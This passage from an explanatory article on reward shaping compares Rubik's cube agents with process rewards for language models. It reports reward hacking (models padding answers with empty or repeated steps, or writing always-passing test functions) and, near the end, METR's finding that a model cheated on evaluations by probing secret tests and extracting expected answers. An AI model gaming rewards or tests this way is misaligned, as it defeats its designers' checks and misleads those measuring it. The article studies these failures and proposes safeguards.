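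The very low score for potential-based shaping should be read with some caution. The researchers used each task's heuristic reward as the potential, but those rewards were designed to be given at every step. Potential-based shaping rewards only the change in potential, so a robot that would have received 1 per step for gripping a handle would instead receive about 1 for taking hold of it and almost nothing afterwards. A potential based on the remaining distance might have done better.

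The learning algorithm probably mattered too. HEPO and the methods in the table used PPO, which is a policy gradient method. Potential-based shaping leaves the average update of such a method unchanged if the agent has complete returns or accurate value estimates. Yang and colleagues also used a policy gradient method in Sokoban, but it learned from stretches of five steps and relied on a network's estimate of all later rewards. Early in training, that estimate was poor, and the shaping reward could supply the missing information. The humanoid robot needed less help because it could already learn to run from its basic reward.

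#### Rewards written by students

Specialists wrote the rewards in these benchmarks, so Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise their reward. Because a reward revised this way may suit only the algorithm it was tested with, half the students worked with HEPO and half with ordinary PPO. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve rewards.

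With nine of the rewards, HEPO achieved a higher task return than PPO trained on the heuristic alone. On a scale where PPO with the specialists' original reward scores 1, HEPO's typical score was 0.94 and PPO's with the heuristic alone was 0.44. One student had given the penalty for large movements a weight of 1, instead of the original 7.5. With this reward, PPO scored 0.30 and HEPO scored 1.68.

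With the other three rewards, neither algorithm learned anything. Two of them gave the distance the wrong sign, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO's requirement doesn't protect against that mistake, because a policy that moves away from the cabinet never opens it, and any other policy that never opens it does just as well.

The same would be true of a poor reward for the cube. Nagel's agent with a level reward for correct stickers solved 10.7% of its test cubes, so HEPO would require the main policy to solve only about that share.

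The methods also differ in what they promise and in what the designer has to provide.

| Method | Guarantee | What the designer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The best policies stay the same | A number for each state |
| UCBVI-Shaped | The average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero, with high probability | A value estimate that is too low by a limited factor |
| Hindsight Experience Replay | None against failure, but no heuristic to exploit | A test for many possible goals |
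| Sibling Rivalry | The best policies for the sparse reward stay the same | A distance between states |
| HEPO | None that it finds the best policy | A heuristic reward and a separate task reward |

### Checks a designer can run

A designer can find many faults before training by testing the reward on a small version of the task. For the cube, this could be Korf's test on the 2×2×2 puzzle, which compares the heuristic with the true distance of every position. Looking at each distance separately is useful because the few positions near the goal hardly affect the overall figure. It also helps to measure how often the turn with the best heuristic value brings the cube closer to solved.

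A poor result is a warning, but Nagel's results on this puzzle showed that it doesn't prove the reward will fail. A good result doesn't prove the reward will work either, since a heuristic can lose its accuracy on a larger puzzle.

The simplest test for a reward loop is to make a move and undo it. The designer adds the reward for the move to γ times the reward for undoing it, and repeats this for every move in many positions. If the total for any pair is above zero, the agent can gain reward by returning to where it started. This test immediately reveals the two-turn loop that appears when the agent is rewarded for every rise in the sticker score.

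Some harmless rewards also fail this test. If the potential is minus the true distance and γ is 0.99, a round trip from a position 17 turns from solved earns about 0.34. Solving the cube earns more, so the best policy is still to solve it.

On a small puzzle, the designer can check a shaped reward by calculating the best policy under it. A program can do this by repeatedly updating a table of values, as in the DeepCubeA example. For the 2×2×2 cube, each round of updates covers about 33 million turns, a modest amount of work for a modern computer. The designer then runs that policy from every position. If it fails to solve even one, the reward has a fault, whether the cause is a long loop, a reason to wait or an incentive to quit. If the reward depends on the best score so far, as Nagel's does, the program must include that score in the state.

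The designer should also calculate the reward for a few successful attempts, which a solver or a person can provide. If a successful attempt earns less than doing nothing, the reward is probably wrong. This check takes minutes and would probably have exposed the reversed signs in the two students' rewards.

None of these tests shows whether an agent will learn, so the designer also has to record the task's success rate during training, separately from the shaped reward. Jeon and colleagues compared their robots only on the basic reward for this reason. If an agent with a level reward idles at 44 correct stickers, its return is high but its success rate is zero, and a graph of the return alone would look like progress.

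Finally, the designer can retrain with the added rewards at a tenth and at ten times their original weight, and with a second learning algorithm. If success depends on one weight or algorithm, the designer has probably tuned the reward to the training setup, and changing either may bring the old faults back.

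## Intermediate rewards in the training of language models

Designers face the same choice when they use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to solve problems. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next step of the solution, often a single line. The designer can give a sparse reward only when the final answer matches a known one, or can add a process reward that scores each step. No simple formula can judge a line of mathematics, so a second network, called a process reward model, produces the scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats these step-by-step rewards as reward shaping.

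Each reward on the cube has a counterpart:

| Rubik's cube | Language model |
|---|---|
| Reward for the solved cube | Reward for a correct final answer |
| Sticker score | Score for each reasoning step |
| Penalty for illegal moves | Reward for using the required format |
| Move cost | Penalty for length |

The comparison fails in some ways. The sticker score is a fixed formula, so a designer can calculate it for any position. A process reward model learns to score from examples and is least reliable on text unlike them. Training pushes the language model towards whatever text scores highest, including text that is scored too highly by mistake, much as Hadar and colleagues' searches went to the positions where the learned distances were most wrong.

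The true distance to a solution is also unknown, so researchers cannot run Korf's test on a page of algebra. Instead, they often use the chance that a model will reach the right answer from a given step, but that chance depends on the model as well as the step.

An agent on the cube has to undo a turn before it can earn the same reward again, but a language model can earn it again by writing another harmless line. A reward loop therefore makes the model's answer longer.

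### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using step scores as the only reward. They used problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and checked the model's answers separately. They ran the experiment with two publicly available process reward models.

The first scorer, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success after each step, and the last estimate is the answer's reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the model never solved more than 3–4% of the problems. The second scorer, from the Qwen family, looks for the first error, and the lowest step score is the answer's reward. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence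 saying it would solve the problem step by step and then stop, which the scorer didn't penalize because the sentence contained no error.

To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had another language model rephrase the answers without changing their mathematics. On problems from the 2025 competition, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when the trained model's answers were rephrased. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but little of it can have come from correct solutions, because accuracy on the training problems was so low.

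The Qwen scorer's output also depended little on the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and left only the solution, the score fell by just 0.07 on average. The scorer therefore cannot have been measuring how close the solution was to answering the question.

They also searched for strings of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string, which often used connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.237 to 0.954. No string worked on the Qwen scorer, yet training against that scorer produced the empty answers, so this test would not have revealed the danger.

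The language model was small and the problems were hard, so its accuracy was already low and could not fall much. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can earn a high process reward and still fail, but it doesn't show how a more capable model would behave.

### Repeating harmless steps

Repetition is another common way to collect step rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for matching human ones. The reward at first measured how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many points. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized unnecessary points. Later in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the scorer to check for repetition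 first.

A different group from CubeBench's had studied this problem in mathematics, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a reward of 5 for a correct answer and up to about 1 for each step. Six harmless steps scoring 0.95 each therefore earned more than a correct answer. The trained model wrote many short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, the step "nothing" scored 0.13, and the whole answer had a return of 146.

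The scorer's training labels help explain why harmless steps scored well. Gao and colleagues had a larger model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. If the larger model can solve a problem 20% of the time, a step that adds nothing leaves that chance unchanged, so it has a 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83% chance of being labelled correct.

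As a remedy, a length penalty has the same weakness as a penalty per move. If each step is penalised by 0.10 and a harmless step scores 0.95, the model still gains 0.85 by adding one. Using artificially lengthened solutions, Gao and colleagues confirmed that the reward could still favour repetition under a constant penalty per step. A penalty large enough to stop repetition would also make the net reward for most useful steps negative, and the model might then do best by stopping early, as an agent does when the penalty for trying is too large.

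#### Clipping and differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step scores. One, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scoring 0.95 receives a reward of 0 and a step scoring 0.13 receives −0.77. Extra steps therefore cannot increase the total reward, just as extra moves cannot under Lin and Liang's negative distance reward.

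The other change, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step receives only the reward for a correct answer, and the step before it receives its full score. If the first three steps of a four-step answer score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the step rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding more steps after the first would not change this total.

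Delta resembles potential-based shaping in that the intermediate scores cancel, but it subtracts the later score from the earlier one. For any step before the last, the rewards from that step onward add up to its score. In the example, the second step is credited with −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Unlike potential-based shaping, Delta therefore gives a policy gradient method information about which steps score higher. A harmless step can still get more credit than a useful one with a lower score, but its score no longer adds to the credit for earlier steps.

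The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The first column of results is for answers generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, and the second is for answers generated with some randomness.

| Training reward | Most likely answer | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
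| Correct answer plus clipped scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answer plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answer plus both changes | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The unmodified step scores made the model less accurate than it had been before training. That figure comes from the first of five passes through the data, and accuracy fell further afterwards. The two changes reversed this loss, but accuracy was only about one point higher than with the sparse reward alone. Gao and colleagues also added a learned score for the whole answer, which made no difference, probably because the program could already check the answer directly.

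### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Adding the scores together may itself cause much of the trouble. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give an example in which a process reward model scored nine steps of an answer as follows:

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

The first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out. The total is 2.54, but the three planning steps alone would earn 2.71. A model that maximizes the total therefore does better to plan and then stop, which is what their models learned to do. (This Cheng is not the one from the DeepQube project.)

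Cheng and colleagues instead set the reward for an answer to its lowest step score. Every step up to the worst one gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. In the example, the first seven steps each get −0.70. Extra steps cannot raise the lowest score, so repeating steps no longer increases the reward.

A comparison of the two methods used three language models and about 8,000 mathematics problems. On the main model, training with the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Training with the lowest step score remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 achieved by rewarding correct answers alone. On one of the tests, it matched the accuracy of rewarding correct answers alone in only about 30% as many training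 steps.

Taking the lowest score still leaves a reason to stop early. In the nine-step example, the planning steps alone would earn 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full answer. Cheng and colleagues found that every model trained only on step scores eventually exploited this. In the main experiment, the process reward rose and accuracy fell sharply at training step 270. The models wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if nothing follows. The reported result of 49.3 comes from the best saved version of the model, before this happened. Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen scorer also used the lowest score, and its one-sentence answers had the same cause.

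Cheng and colleagues prevented this failure in the main experiment by supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems and rewarding the model for matching them, while keeping the step scores for all the problems. Training stayed stable, and the average score rose to 53.3. Most of the five-point advantage over rewarding correct answers alone came from one small test, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The advantage was 3.8 points on the second language model and 2.7 on the third.

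A model can also exploit the way a program divides an answer into steps. In another version, Cheng and colleagues compared each answer with a baseline that penalized answers with more steps. The model learned to write everything as a single long step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to score. This differs from the cube, where the rules define a move, because a language model's writing determines where its steps begin and end.

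### Rewarding a better chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed a difference reward based on the chance of success. A separate language model, called the prover, completes the solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before the step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.20. A process reward model then learns to predict these changes, so training doesn't require new completions for every step.

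The choice between a level reward and a difference reward matters when a step adds nothing. Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 95% of the time, whether or not the answer first restates the question. A level reward gives 0.95 for every restatement, while a difference reward gives 0. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the level with strong provers, their models learned only to rephrase the question and never solved it, much as Nagel's agent stayed in positions with high scores.

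A very strong prover can recover from almost any step and a very weak one fails whatever the step, so in both cases the chance of success hardly changes and good steps look no better than bad ones. Using the model being trained as its own prover adds nothing, because a standard policy gradient update already compares each step with the model's usual results.

Setlur and colleagues trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding the difference reward improved test accuracy by more than 7% compared with rewarding the outcome alone, and the models reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Earlier automated process rewards had improved results by only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both models, so a useful prover doesn't have to be better at the task than the model it guides.

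Setlur and colleagues relate their reward to potential functions, but its benefit depends on departing from potential-based shaping. Each step gets credit only for its own change in potential, not for later changes, which would cancel it out. As a result, the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. They instead prove that a training update improves the model more when the prover's scores distinguish clearly between the steps the model might take, without contradicting the model's own chances of success too much.

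### Rewarding only the checked answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and format. Rules checked answers to mathematics problems, and test cases checked programs. On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In the report, DeepSeek's researchers give two reasons for avoiding learned reward models, whether they score steps or whole answers. They had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and keeping the reward model up to date would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes their account of an earlier, abandoned attempt to use process rewards, in which they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step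 was correct.

Sparse rewards worked here because the model could already solve some problems. For each question, DeepSeek's program generated 16 answers and compared each one's reward with the group's average. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. An untrained agent would practically never solve a well-scrambled cube. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, also notes that results depend on how well the original model covers answers that earn rewards.

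Language models can face the cube's original problem when they work on puzzles. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes experiments on puzzles chosen because they are unlike ordinary text, including the 2×2×2 cube, Sudoku and Sokoban. For each task, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. The cube's perplexity was 24.38, compared with 6 for random guessing, so the model started with little relevant knowledge.

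A designer can provide worked solutions instead of waiting for a model to find them by chance. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes models trained on 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 cube positions paired with their shortest solutions, counted in face turns. Researchers could also use such data to test a process reward model, because the true distance to the solved state is known after every move.

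#### Format, language and length

DeepSeek's format reward required the model to put its reasoning between special markers. Like a penalty for illegal moves, this made answers usable but not necessarily correct. The format reward had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer, so if each is worth 1, a well-formatted wrong answer earns half as much as a well-formatted correct one. The two rewards don't conflict, so the best policy earns both. But if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, only the format reward distinguishes them, and the model learns only formatting from that group.

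The company later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because the model often mixed English and Chinese. The reward slightly lowered performance, but the researchers kept it because people found the result easier to read. They wanted consistent language for its own sake, so the reward was part of the goal as well as a guide.

For general tasks such as writing, which no rule can check, DeepSeek used learned reward models. It included these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the model scores highly without doing what the designer wanted.

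The rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero contained no length penalty, and its answers became much longer as its accuracy rose. A penalty from the start might have discouraged the checking and reconsidering in those longer answers. But the finished DeepSeek-R1 wrote too much on simple questions, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of their paper. They conclude that this kind of training needs hard questions, enough computing power and a reliable way to check answers.

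### When the check itself is wrong

Even without intermediate rewards, an agent can exploit a sparse reward if the check for success is too weak. If a program declares the cube solved when all nine stickers on the front face match, an agent can earn the full reward by completing only that face. Potential-based shaping would not help, because it preserves the best policy for the reward as written, which is to complete one face.

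*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar fault in training a model to write computer programs. The model earned its reward by passing a test function, but it could write its own version that always passed. Once it learned to do this during training, up to 49.8% of its responses contained such a function and an incorrect solution. The researchers detected the problem by running a separate set of correct tests. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model reduced the cheating, but also kept accuracy within three points of the original model's.

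In one run by Cheng and colleagues with the process rewards doubled, the program that checked final answers began to wrongly accept some long, highly repetitive responses. Each accepted response reinforced the repetition, and accuracy collapsed within five steps. The researchers tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

Checking only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists correct answers reached through incorrect steps as a common form of reward hacking. A sound process reward could catch these cases by scoring each step, so omitting step scores has a drawback too.

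A misleading intermediate reward and a faulty check need different remedies:

| | Misleading intermediate reward | Faulty check of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Example on the cube | The agent keeps 44 correct stickers | The agent completes only the face that the program checks |
| Example in a language model | The model repeats harmless steps | The model writes its own passing test |
| What the designer sees | The total reward rises but measured success doesn't | The reward and measured success both rise |
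| Effect of removing intermediate rewards | The reward again matches the goal, though learning may be slow | The fault remains |
| Remedy | Change or remove the intermediate reward | Repair the check, and compare it with a separate one |

The same weakness affects tests of finished models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

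The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the resulting estimate is so uncertain. If METR had relied on the automatic scores alone, its estimate would have been at least 24 times as high, which shows how much a faulty check can distort a result. The experiment doesn't show which training rewards, if any, caused the cheating.
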